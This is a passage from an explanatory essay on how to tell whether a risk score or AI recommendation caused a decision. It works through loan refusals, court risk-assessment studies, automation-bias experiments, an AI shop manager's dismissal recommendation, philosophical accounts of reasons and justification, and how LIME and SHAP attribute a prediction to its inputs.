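The one-third figure compares a high score with no score, but the applicant may care more about whether a *low* score would have got her the loan. The figure also counts only the refusals that would not have happened without the score, so it leaves out any that the score caused but that would have happened anyway. In *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, Greenland and Robins (1988) made the corresponding point about disease, that an exposure can cause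 a case that would have occurred anyway by another route. The 40 applicants in the table's top row whom officers would decline with or without the score might all have been declined by officers who looked only at the score.

### Why this does not settle one applicant's case

Even if PN is one third, the manager can't tell the applicant that the score was one-third responsible for her refusal, or even that there is a one-in-three chance that it made the difference in her case. The figure describes a mixed group, and anything else the lender knows about her may change the probability for her.

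Suppose 30 of the 100 applicants had an unpaid court debt, and officers declined all 30 with or without the score. Of the other 70, officers declined 30 with the score and 10 without it. The totals are still 60 and 40, but the probability that the score was necessary is now zero for an applicant with a court debt and at least (30 − 10)/30, or two thirds, for one without. The experiment is the same, and the probability changed only because the applicants were divided by one more fact. Dividing them by another could change it again.

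Courts have met the same difficulty in claims about toxic substances, where a claimant usually has to show that the exposure more likely than not caused the illness. Some American courts have looked for evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk, because a doubled risk implies a PN of at least one half. Refusals were only 1.5 times as common when the score was shown, so on that approach the applicant would fail to prove that the score made the difference. That failure would not prove that the score made no difference.

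### What happens when researchers hide the score

Much of the best evidence from real decisions comes from American criminal courts. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The software there used an arrested person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they would miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. The judge received the scores in randomly chosen cases and decided the rest without them. In early data on 1,891 cases, providing the scores had little overall effect on whether the judge required cash bail or on the amount.

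One explanation is that judges ignored the scores. Another is that they already knew what the scores were based on, since they could see the criminal history themselves, and would mostly have made the same decisions anyway. A third is that the scores moved different cases in opposite directions. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence of this: with the scores, judges seemed to be more lenient towards women and stricter with men whom the software rated as risky. If that pattern is real, the scores changed more decisions than the small average effect reflects, and the assumption needed for an exact PN fails.

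Other studies have found clearer effects. Virginia gave its judges risk scores to steer the lowest-risk nonviolent offenders away from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants with higher scores then received longer sentences and those with lower scores received shorter ones. But judges were consistently lenient with young defendants, whom the software rated as high-risk largely because of their age, and they appeared to use the scores less over time. So the software affected older defendants' sentences more than young defendants', and it probably had more effect in the early years than later.

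A score often comes with a recommendation, which can itself affect the decision. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compares Kentucky bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they did not. In cases near the borderline, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 40%. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protects judges from blame, because they can point to it if someone they release goes on to commit a violent crime. Similarly, the loan officer may decline at 26% because he believes the number, or because he doesn't want to be the one who approved a loan against the recommendation. An earlier study, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019), found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

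When an officer overrides a prediction, the officer clearly made a difference to the decision but may not have added any knowledge. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares bail judges' overrides with what the algorithm would have done. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they used relevant information that it lacked. Telling someone that a person reviewed their case therefore doesn't tell them which kind of judge they had.

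### Following advice that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a computer's suggestion over other evidence, including what one can see for oneself. Researchers usually test for it by planting mistakes among the suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced readers were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%.

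Very experienced readers erred on about 54% of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion and 18% of those with a correct one. If the two sets were equally hard to read, the formula for PN implies that the wrong suggestion was necessary for at least two thirds of the errors that followed it. That is twice the minimum share in the loan experiment, even though these readers were professionals who could see the image themselves.

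Training people to use AI does not seem to stop its errors from affecting their decisions. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 AI-trained doctors a chatbot's advice on six written cases. The doctors were randomly assigned to receive either sound advice on all six cases or advice with deliberate errors in three. Average diagnostic scores were 85% with the sound advice and 73% with the flawed advice.

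In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with help from simulated AI. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or when its recommendations favoured no race. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some were swayed even though they rated the recommendations as poor or unimportant, so an officer's sincere statement that he ignored the score is weak evidence that it didn't influence him.

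People can also give predictions too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw AI predictions. On average, the predictions did not improve their diagnoses, partly because the radiologists gave too little weight to them relative to their own reading.

The effects in the planted-error studies are much larger than the effect in Dane County. Part of the reason is probably that those studies compare right advice with wrong advice, which is a bigger change than showing or hiding a score. Study participants also have less at stake than a judge and may have less information. The effects vary too much for a lender to rely on a figure from someone else's experiment, so to find out how often its scores change its officers' decisions, it will have to hide some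 scores.

### Who dismissed the shop worker?

In August 2026 the research company Andon Labs announced what it believed was the first dismissal of a human employee by an AI. The AI, an agent called Luna built on Anthropic's Claude, manages a small shop in San Francisco, where it hires the staff and sets their shifts. In December KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* still introduced the story by saying that an AI had fired a human.

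Andon Labs described the dismissal more cautiously in its own post, quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), as a single event and "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act". The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna, the agent, had written a staff handbook that said three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days would lead to a formal written warning and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The handbook was no longer in its memory, so Andon Labs staff told it to search for the rules and then to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit".

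*AI-Informed Dismissal* (Corbeels, 2026) reports that Luna first recommended a formal warning, then changed to dismissal after a human manager described earlier offline conversations about the worker's performance and asked again about fit. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that the manager told Luna the worker had already received warnings. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, people at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

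The reminder passes the but-for test, at least for the timing, because Luna had tolerated the lateness for months and gave no sign of stopping. The company's approval passes too, because Andon Labs is the legal employer and could have refused. It had used this power before. Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026) describes the company's staff making an AI manager withdraw its permission for an employee to work every day for a month, which would have broken labour law.

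It is much harder to say whether Luna's recommendation made a difference. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that a human manager would have dismissed the worker much sooner. If so, putting an AI in charge delayed the dismissal, and "an AI fired him" suggests almost the opposite. We also don't know what the company would have done if Luna had stuck to a warning. Petersson said that the company would step in over an illegal or unethical decision, which suggests that it would have let a warning stand. But when Luna proposed a warning, the manager supplied more information and asked again. If the staff would have dismissed the worker anyway, this is a case of pre-emption, in which the recommendation led to the dismissal but the worker would have lost the job without it.

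The manager's extra information looks like a cause of the change from warning to dismissal, since the change came straight after it. But the manager also repeated the question about fit, and either might have been enough. Accounts of earlier warnings conflict. The Next Web reports that Luna had issued progressive warnings for months, *The AI Manager Wrote the Rule* (Goryachev, 2026) says that it issued none, and Huxiu says that it never sent a formal one. Most of this conflict would be resolved if Luna had given informal reminders. The conflict matters because under the handbook a formal warning came before dismissal, so a statement that warnings had already been given would remove the main reason for proposing one. Lateness may not have been decisive by itself, since Pirate Wires reports that the company's account also cited other behavioural problems.

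An AI manager's decisions are easier to test than a human's because people can run the AI again. Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models and said that the most advanced ones reached the same verdict, while weaker ones were more hesitant. So using a different top model would probably have made no difference, but using a weaker one might have. To test the manager's part, the company would need to rerun the same model from the point where Luna proposed a warning, without the manager's next message. If Luna kept to the warning in most of those runs, the message was probably necessary for the recommendation. The company cannot rerun its own staff, so it can only ask them whether they would have accepted a warning.

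## Causes, reasons and justifications

If the applicant asks the loan officer why he declined her, he will probably give a reason, such as that her account history was too short. That reason might explain why he declined, or it might show that declining was sensible. Philosophers distinguish between the two because an officer can have an excellent reason to decline an applicant but decline for a different one.

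### The reason someone acted on and the reasons available

A motivating reason is the consideration on which somebody acted. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) quotes the philosopher Maria Alvarez, who describes it as something that counts in favour of the action "in the agent's eyes". A motivating reason can be false. Someone who eats spinach in the mistaken belief that it is a good source of iron has still eaten it for that reason. A normative reason is, in T. M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A justification is an argument from normative reasons that a decision was acceptable.

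The same fact can be both a motivating and a normative reason. Jonathan Dancy says he uses these two words only to remind the reader which question he is asking about a reason. The short history may be both what the officer acted on and a good ground for refusing.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives an example of a reason that explains an action without justifying it. John thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease, so he donates blood, knowing that the donation service will test it and tell him the result. His reason does not justify the donation, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

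The reverse is more of a problem for organisations. Suppose a letter in the applicant's file shows that she took out another large loan last week. That is a good normative reason to decline her. But the officer saw the 26% and declined her without opening the file, so the fact that best justifies the decision had no part in producing it. A manager who finds the letter a month later can truthfully tell her that the new loan would have been a good reason to decline her, but not that the organisation declined her because of it.

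In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson argued that when we say someone acted because of a reason, the "because" is causal. A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without having done it for that reason. On his view, she acts for that reason only if it causes her action. If Davidson is right, whatever makes causes hard to identify also makes motivating reasons hard to identify. Babic and colleagues follow him in describing an agent's "causal reason" as the one without which the action would not have occurred. This is the but-for test, which again fails in cases of pre-emption. If an officer declines on seeing a prediction of 26%, but would have declined anyway after reading the file, she acts on the prediction, yet the test implies that it is not her reason.

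Many causes of a decision are not anyone's reason for it. If the lender trained its model on loans from a recession, that may have made the difference between approval and refusal, but nobody thought the recession counted in favour of refusing this applicant. If the decision was fully automated, even her card use was only a cause, because no person considered it. The people who set the 20% threshold had a reason, perhaps that a default costs four times as much as a lost customer, but it was a reason for the rule, which they set without knowing about her.

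### Can a committee have a reason?

The reasons discussed so far belong to individuals, but the applicant's letter will use "we". Suppose she asks for a larger loan, secured on her car, and the lender sends the request to a committee of three. The committee's rule is to lend only if the borrower can repay and the security is adequate.

| Member | Can she repay? | Is the security adequate? | Vote |
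|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Lend |
| Ben | Yes | No | Decline |
| Carla | No | Yes | Decline |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Decline |

The committee declines her application by two votes to one. Yet a majority thinks she can repay and a majority thinks the security is adequate, so neither possible ground for refusal has majority support. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. If the members had voted on the two questions separately and then applied their rule, they would have lent the money, even though two of the three opposed the loan.

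Christian List and Philip Pettit built a theory of group agency on this problem, which Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, set out and dispute. List and Pettit wanted a procedure for turning members' views into group views that meets four conditions:

- It works for any combination of views, provided each member's own views are consistent and complete.
- The group's views come out consistent and complete.
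- Every member has equal weight.
- The group's view on each question depends only on the members' views on that question, and in the same way for every question.

No procedure can meet all four conditions. Taking a majority vote on everything breaks the second, since the committee accepts that she can repay, that the security is adequate and that it should lend if both are true, and then refuses to lend. Voting on the two questions first breaks the fourth, because the result does not depend on what the members think about lending. List and Pettit recommend giving up the fourth. A group can then hold a position that most of its members reject, and List and Pettit conclude that such groups are agents in their own right.

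Alexander and Morley reply that facts about a group's members can fully explain how it breaks any of these conditions. They draw on 21 interviews about the International Accounting Standards Board, whose accounting rules more than a hundred countries have adopted. Two people chose the first fourteen board members, largely for being like-minded, so the board never had to handle every possible combination of views. The board was also inconsistent. It withdrew one proposed standard because the definition of a liability clashed with the board's own framework, but left a very similar definition in force in another standard. Alexander and Morley attribute this to the limits of people who have to think through many pages of regulation. They accept that there could conceivably be a group agent that nobody could explain through its members, but see little evidence that one exists.

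For a single loan decision they seem to be right. The table and the voting rule explain the refusal completely, but they do not provide a reason that the committee shared, and the manager should not invent one. The manager can truthfully say that one member doubted the applicant could repay, another doubted the security, and two votes are enough to decline, but not that the committee thought the applicant could not repay.

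If the lender replaces Carla with its model and counts any prediction above 20% as a vote to decline, a prediction of 26% leads the committee to decline again by two to one. The committee would have lent if the model had predicted 14%, so the prediction made a difference, as did Ben's doubts about the security. The manager could have asked Carla why she believed what she did about the applicant, but the model only produced a number, which the threshold turned into a vote. Anyone looking for the reason behind that vote has to ask whoever chose 20%. The model also has no output about the car, so the remaining members split one to one on the security, and a committee that voted on the two questions first would now reach no answer. Alexander and Morley's kind of explanation still works here, but it has to include people who did not attend the meeting.

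A consideration probably counts as the lender's own reason when people with the authority to set policy adopted it as policy, and the person or system that decided the case applied that policy. "We do not lend above 20%, because defaults cost us far more than lost customers" could then be the lender's motivating reason for its rule, but not if somebody copied the threshold from a competitor and worked out the costs later.

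### The case for justifying a model without explaining it

Since a model's output may have nobody's reasons behind it, perhaps people should stop asking for them. Babic and colleagues argue for something close to this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A good explanation of a decision gives the motivating reasons for it.
2. Post hoc explanation methods cannot supply these for an opaque model. LIME and SHAP, as Babic and colleagues describe them, fit a simpler model to the output afterwards, without revealing how the original works.
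3. A justification needs only normative reasons, which people can work out without seeing inside the model.
4. People can reasonably trust something that they do not understand.
5. What matters morally to someone subject to an automated decision is a right to a justification, not a right to an explanation.

They conclude that people can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if nobody can explain it. They think people rather than software should write the justifications, because facts alone cannot settle which values should take priority. They also think the duty to provide a justification varies. Justifying each prediction would make little sense in high-speed share trading, but justification is important when an organisation distributes something scarce, such as medical care.

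Their main analogy is an American federal appeals court. The appeal judges generally accept the facts as the trial court found them, then ask whether the trial judge made legal errors and whether the stated reasons are sound. They do not ask what motivated the judge. A trial judge who used to be a prosecutor may be too friendly to the police, but the decision still stands if the written opinion is sound. Babic and colleagues allow an exception for extreme cases, such as evidence of a bribe.

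The trial judge has at least written an opinion, but an opaque model leaves none, so the lender would be writing the original opinion after the decision and then approving it. Babic and colleagues partly acknowledge this by describing an appeal as a second look at an existing justification. Courts also sometimes consider what a decision-maker relied on. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, cite the American rule that a court may uphold a government agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on at the time.

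Their other main example is a queue for kidneys. Software has placed a patient called Tom low in the queue, and he wants to know why. A justification would compare him with other patients on how badly he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long he would live with it. It would also stay within limits, such as never counting race. Babic and colleagues then imagine a queue of 100 patients that seems hard to justify. The first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties in poor health, and the last 50 to Black patients in their twenties in good health. Tom is Black and has place 57.

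They add that someone might try to defend the queue if a random draw had produced the order. They think a draw could be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency but would ordinarily be wrong for organs. (A fair draw would separate the two groups in this way about once in 10²⁹ attempts.) The same queue might therefore be easier to defend if it came from a draw than if it came from a preference for white patients, so one has to know what caused the order to know which defence is available.

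The same thing happens in their example of a flu outbreak, where a hospital treats the sickest patients first and refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy may be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital is worse at recognising illness in Black patients. So a justification often needs some causal explanation, though not necessarily of the model's inner workings. The hospital could learn a lot by checking how often it missed serious illness in each group.

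### Does a model have reasons to give?

The first premise, that explanations should give motivating reasons, is doubtful for software. Babic and colleagues say that machines do not generally have discernible motivations. If so, no method could find any, and it is odd to criticise LIME and SHAP in particular for failing to do so. The lender can instead give a causal explanation from a re-run, such as "with low card use in your file, we would have approved you". This requires neither a motive nor access to the model's internal calculations.

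Baum and colleagues use a looser definition. For them, a system's motivating reasons are the pieces of information that play the right role in determining its output, whether or not the system is aware of anything. A simpler model that stayed close enough to the original could then give those reasons approximately, and they regard LIME as a useful starting point. This contradicts the second premise of Babic and colleagues. The disagreement is partly verbal, but it also depends on whether the approximations are faithful to the software.

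Baum and colleagues also point out a weakness in explanations like "with low card use". They imagine April, a job applicant whose mother bribed Yale to admit her. The hiring system would have recommended April without the bribe. A manager who learns only this cannot tell whether the system treated the bribe as a sign of bad character or merely stopped counting the Yale degree in her favour, and he might agree with one reason but not the other. The lender could resolve a similar ambiguity about card use and account history by running the model on all four combinations of the two features, but dozens of features would produce too many combinations to run.

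Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explanations that treat the model as if it had beliefs and goals. People already do this with chess computers, because it is much easier to predict a move by supposing that the computer wants to win than by tracing its code. They likewise explain a council's ban on tall buildings by what the council believed and wanted, without scanning councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that such an explanation is often enough for judging a decision if it is short and lets people predict what the system will do in other cases. In one well-known example, software told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "it believes that snow means wolf" is crude, but it is enough for people to reject the classification.

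An explanation can predict decisions correctly without identifying their cause. Suppose that a model uses card use but ignores late payment, and that applicants with high card use also tend to pay bills late. The explanation "the lender thinks late payers are risky" might then predict the lender's decisions quite well, but an applicant who believed it and started paying on time would not improve their chances. Zerilli accepts that an explanation citing race would be somewhat misleading if the model had actually used age and criminal record, but thinks it would still be valuable if it predicted the scores. That may be true for someone auditing the model for unequal effects, but such an explanation is much less useful to someone who wants to know what to change or dispute.

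Zerilli also says that some cases need a fuller explanation. One hospital model associated asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because doctors treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. Someone who knew only that the model "believed" asthma was a good sign could not tell whether to follow its predictions.

### What an officer needs when he disagrees

Babic and colleagues mostly consider the person affected by a decision, whereas Baum and colleagues start from the person who makes it. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, rejects April, a Black woman, because an accredited system recommended it. The system is biased, but Herbert has no way of knowing that. They argue that people are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing under the relevant description. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April, but he cannot know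 that he is discriminating against her, so he is not responsible for the discrimination. April therefore has no one she can properly blame, even though a person made the final decision.

Baum and colleagues then suppose that Herbert had put April among his top three candidates and the system had not. The system may be biased, or it may have found that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs, which Herbert had missed. Without the system's reasons he cannot tell which is true, and they say that whichever way he decides will be arbitrary. If he follows the system only when its recommendation matches his own, there was no point in buying it.

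However, following the system is hardly arbitrary if it has usually been right when it and Herbert disagreed. Baum and colleagues concede this for some cases, but note that the two may have equally good track records, and that it is hard to establish who was right about a job candidate. Lending records are also incomplete, even though borrowers either repay or do not, because a lender that declines everyone above 20% stops learning whether such people would have repaid. Its record is therefore thinnest for the applicants about whom a sympathetic officer would disagree with the model.

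Even with a good track record to rely on, the officer would not know when to make an exception. If he knew that a short account history had raised the prediction to 26%, and that the applicant had just moved from abroad and had a long account history there, he would have a specific reason to doubt the prediction. So the argument of Baum and colleagues is strongest where the officer has information that the model lacks. Where he has none, deferring to a well-tested prediction seems reasonable even if nobody can explain it.

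### Is a good record enough for trust?

Babic and colleagues use paracetamol to support their claim about trust. Doctors do not fully understand how it relieves pain, but people trust it because of clinical testing and the institutions that oversee medicines. This shows that it can be reasonable to trust something without knowing how it works. But a randomised drug trial provides causal evidence that the drug works. A lender's accuracy figures show that its predictions tend to come true, which is not evidence that it treats each applicant acceptably.

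Babic and colleagues also argue that understanding how a process works does not guarantee trust in it, and can be sufficient for distrust. A transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating organs might cut a patient's chance of fair treatment by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone who learned of this rule would trust the system less. If the same rule were inside an opaque model, and 50 of 10,000 patients drove such cars, it would deprive about five of them of fair treatment. That is far too few to show up in a general test of reliability, so everyone would wrongly go on trusting the model. The fact that understanding can lead to distrust is therefore a good argument for seeking it.

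They require the model to be justifiable as well as reliable. But the red-car rule makes the model unjustifiable in a way that no one would notice from its results. Their conclusion is more convincing if "justifiable" means that somebody has looked hard for such rules, for example by re-running the model with one fact changed. That search would already give the lender a good part of a causal explanation.

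### Whether the applicant has a right to an explanation

The letter about the second loan would still justify a refusal if the officer had declined the applicant because of her race. But she would surely have a complaint, so a justification can't be all that matters to her. Babic and Cohen had themselves argued in 2023 that blaming someone usually requires knowing the reasons that motivated them.

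A more ordinary problem is a mistake in the file. Suppose the applicant has had her account for nine years but a clerk typed nine months. The model may be reliable and the threshold sensible, but with the correct history her prediction would have been 18% and the lender would have approved her. Babic and colleagues could answer that a refusal based on a false fact was never justified. But she can correct the mistake only if somebody tells her that the length of her history affected the decision.

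Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* bases a moral right on this kind of need, which she calls informed self-advocacy. People can pursue their interests within an institution, and object when it goes wrong, only if they know how it makes decisions about them. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* mentions the automated grades that replaced final exams for many British pupils during the pandemic. The calculation used each school's expected performance, and pupils at weaker schools got lower grades. A pupil who knew only that the grades were accurate overall would not have known what to object to.

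Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, derive the right to an explanation from consent. A company asks people to agree to its use of their data, but with machine learning it cannot fully say in advance what that use will be. The consent is therefore incomplete, and the company is in effect asking for trust. Kim and Routledge argue that it can support that trust by being ready to explain itself later. Anyone it harms should get a "remedial" explanation of what went wrong and who must correct it. Everyone else whose data it uses should be able to ask for an "updating" explanation, to help them decide whether to keep trusting it.

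Their example of a case that needs a remedial explanation involves a married couple who applied for the Apple Card. The couple filed joint tax returns and the wife had the higher credit score, but the husband received a credit limit twenty times hers. Customer service blamed the algorithm.

They also say what an explanation could contain. If the model adds up an applicant's characteristics *x*, each multiplied by a weight *β*, then the result for person *i* is

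$$y_i = \beta_0 x_{i,0} + \beta_1 x_{i,1} + \dots + \beta_K x_{i,K}.$$

A general explanation would list the largest weights. An explanation of one person's result would list the largest products of weight and characteristic, because a moderate weight can have a large effect when the person's value is extreme. This is clear and practical for models that add up weighted characteristics, but in the lender's model the effect of a short history depends on card use, so it has no single weight to report.

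Kim and Routledge acknowledge that where an organisation does not need consent, the argument from consent gives the right much less support. A defendant whom a court scores before a bail hearing did not choose to be scored, but seems to have at least as strong a claim to an explanation as a loan applicant, who chose to apply. Vredenburgh's argument covers the defendant better. It also fits the lender's case well, since for self-advocacy the applicant mostly needs the causal information that a re-run can provide.

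### "We decline to keep losses low"

Many organisations explain a decision to the applicant by stating its purpose, and such explanations are popular. Bramley, Albrecht and colleagues (2024) found that people rated purpose-based explanations of self-driving cars' behaviour more highly than counterfactual ones. In business, the main evidence comes from *Denied by an (unexplainable) algorithm* (Tomaino, Abdulhalim and colleagues, 2022), a study conducted with a company whose software blocked purchases when it classified buyers as lacking the funds.

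INSEAD Knowledge's *How to Appease Your Customers After Your Algorithm Rejects Them* gives the researchers' own account of the field experiment, which covered 16,399 declined purchases averaging about $164. The usual message said only that the company had blocked the purchase because of "customer-related issues". For every seventh purchase, the researchers added a sentence saying that the company blocks such purchases "to ensure the financial well-being of our customers". Every customer who got the usual message contacted customer support. Those who got the extra sentence were 7.4% less likely to do so, or roughly 170 fewer inquiries from about 2,300 refusals. When they did make contact, support staff closed their inquiries almost two hours faster on average.

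Three online experiments used a test of visual perception to examine when explaining a purpose is enough to satisfy people. In one, participants who could retake the test were more satisfied if they had learned where they went wrong than if they had learned only the purpose. Those who could not retake it were equally satisfied with either explanation. In another, the researchers unexpectedly gave participants extra work. Participants were more satisfied with an openly unfair explanation, that the researchers had singled them out for unpaid labour, than with no explanation. In the last, participants were least satisfied when the researchers added that a "black-box algorithm which cannot be explained" had selected them. They were equally satisfied whether the researchers described the selection mechanism plainly or left it out.

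In the 2020 version of the paper, Tomaino and colleagues reported that people saw explanations by purpose as fair even when an algorithm with a fair goal used an unfair mechanism. A manager could draw the unpleasant lesson that it works to state a worthy aim and keep quiet about the method. Customer satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that an explanation was adequate. Babic and colleagues worry about justifications that serve only to placate people, and these experiments suggest that placating them is easy.

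The stated purpose, customers' "financial well-being", may not be the real one. The company let some trusted customers buy without sufficient funds because it presumed they would soon top up their accounts. That sounds at least partly like protecting the company's own money, and customers' well-being may be a normative reason that nobody acted on.

"We decline to keep losses low" is probably an honest account of why the lender has a threshold. But it does not explain why the lender approved the applicant's neighbour at 18% and refused her, since the lender could say the same to everyone it refuses. It also does not mention her account history, which she may be able to correct. Nor does it show that the threshold keeps losses low. Suppose the lender had set the threshold at 10% and refused 100 people with a predicted risk of 15%. Lending to them would have cost it about 60 units in defaults,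 while refusing them would have cost it 85 in lost customers. The threshold would have increased its losses, but its manager could still truthfully say that the rule was meant to keep them low.

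## What explanation software reveals about an opaque model

A manager who cannot understand the lender's model can run explanation software on it and tell the applicant that the software lists card use as the main factor. To judge whether that explains why she was refused, the manager needs to know what the software measured, because the common methods measure different things.

LIME, SHAP and counterfactual search all work from outside the model. They alter the applicant's record, run the model on the altered versions and summarise how the output changes. The lender can do this by hand for two yes-or-no features, which have only four combinations, but 50 such features have about 10¹⁵. The software can therefore try only some of them, and the explanation depends a good deal on which ones it tries and on how somebody decides to condense the results into a few numbers or words.

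### LIME fits a simple model nearby

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which approximates the model in the neighbourhood of one case. The software takes these steps:

1. It makes many copies of the applicant's record and changes some features in each.
2. It runs the model on every copy and stores the predictions.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
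4. It fits a simple model to the predictions, usually a weighted sum of a few features, and cares most about matching the closest copies.
5. It reports the weights in that simple model as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises

$$L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g),$$

where *f* is the original model, $\pi_x$ measures closeness to the applicant *x*, *L* measures how badly *g* matches *f* near her, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

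The loan case has only four versions to try. If LIME weights them equally, the best-fitting sum is 9%, plus 10 points for high card use and 6 for a short history. This sum is one point off for every version, and gives the applicant 25% instead of 26%. If LIME gives no weight to the version that differs from hers in both features, the points become 12 and 8. The sum then matches her prediction exactly, but gives 6% instead of 10% for someone with neither feature. The two results differ only because of the definition of "nearby", which the user sets.

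Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no weighted sum that approximates it well. The software can estimate how badly the sum fits and show the user this estimate, which a manager should want to see.

LIME can still find real problems. One model sorted online posts into Christian and atheist ones with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME showed that the model relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them atheist.

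### SHAP shares out the prediction

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are features, and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's prediction and a reference prediction. The software starts from the reference, switches the features one at a time to the applicant's values and notes how far each switch moves the prediction. The size of a move can depend on which features have already switched, so the software averages over every possible order. For feature *i* out of a set *F*, the result is its Shapley value:

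$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and the others take values from the reference group. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* switch before *i*. With two features, this fraction is always one half.

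The reference applicant has neither high card use nor a short history, and their prediction is 10%. High card use raises the prediction by 8 points if it is added first and 12 if it is added second, so its SHAP value is the average, 10. A short history raises it by 4 points if added first and 8 if added second, so its SHAP value is 6. The two values add up to the 16-point difference between 10% and the 26% predicted for an applicant with both, and high card use is the main reason for that difference.

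Now suppose that the lender uses a population in which 90% have high card use and 10% have short histories, independently of each other. The average prediction is

$$0.81 \times 18 + 0.09 \times 26 + 0.01 \times 14 + 0.09 \times 10 = 17.96\%.$$

| Reference | Reference prediction | Card use adds (first, second) | SHAP value of card use | Short history adds (first, second) | SHAP value of short history |
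|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with neither feature | 10% | 8, 12 | 10 | 4, 8 | 6 |
| The population | 17.96% | 0.84, 1.20 | 1.02 | 6.84, 7.20 | 7.02 |

The main reason is now her short history, although the model and the applicant are the same. Both calculations are correct. The first explains why her predicted risk is higher than that of someone with neither feature, and the second explains why it is higher than average. Card use explains little of the gap from the average because nearly everyone else has high card use too. Lipton's point about contrasts applies here as well, but a letter that gives a "main reason" will probably not mention the comparison.

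The population figures could also mislead the manager about the decision. Lower card use would have cut the applicant's prediction by 12 points, and the prediction was only 6 points above the threshold. But the figures attribute just 1 point to card use, so the manager could conclude that lowering it would not have reversed the refusal. Changing either feature would have reversed the refusal, whichever reference the software used.

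Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only feature contributions with three desirable properties. They add up to the prediction, a missing feature has a value of zero, and a feature's value never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds more. LIME with equal weights lacks the first property, since 9 + 10 + 6 is 25, not 26. But Shapley values are unique only once somebody has chosen the reference, and the proof does not show which reference to choose.

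In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) used simulated credit records to measure how much the choice of comparison group matters. They explained 400 refusals in each of five simulations, comparing each refused applicant both with random applicants who had narrowly passed and with the narrow passes most similar to that applicant. The leading reason differed between the two comparisons for 32% of applicants. When they kept the comparison group fixed and replaced the fitted model with the true risk formula, the leading reason changed for only about 7%. In the most extreme case, the applicant used 53% of their credit limit. The random group also averaged 53%, so credit use contributed almost nothing to the explanation. The similar group averaged 27%, and credit use became the leading reason.

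*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) proposes this kind of calculation for finding the reasons that American lenders must give applicants they refuse. According to Sudjianto and Burakov, the official guidance allows lenders to compare a refused applicant with applicants near the passing score or with all applicants. Two lenders that follow this guidance could therefore give the same person different main reasons for the same prediction.

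### From the prediction to the decision

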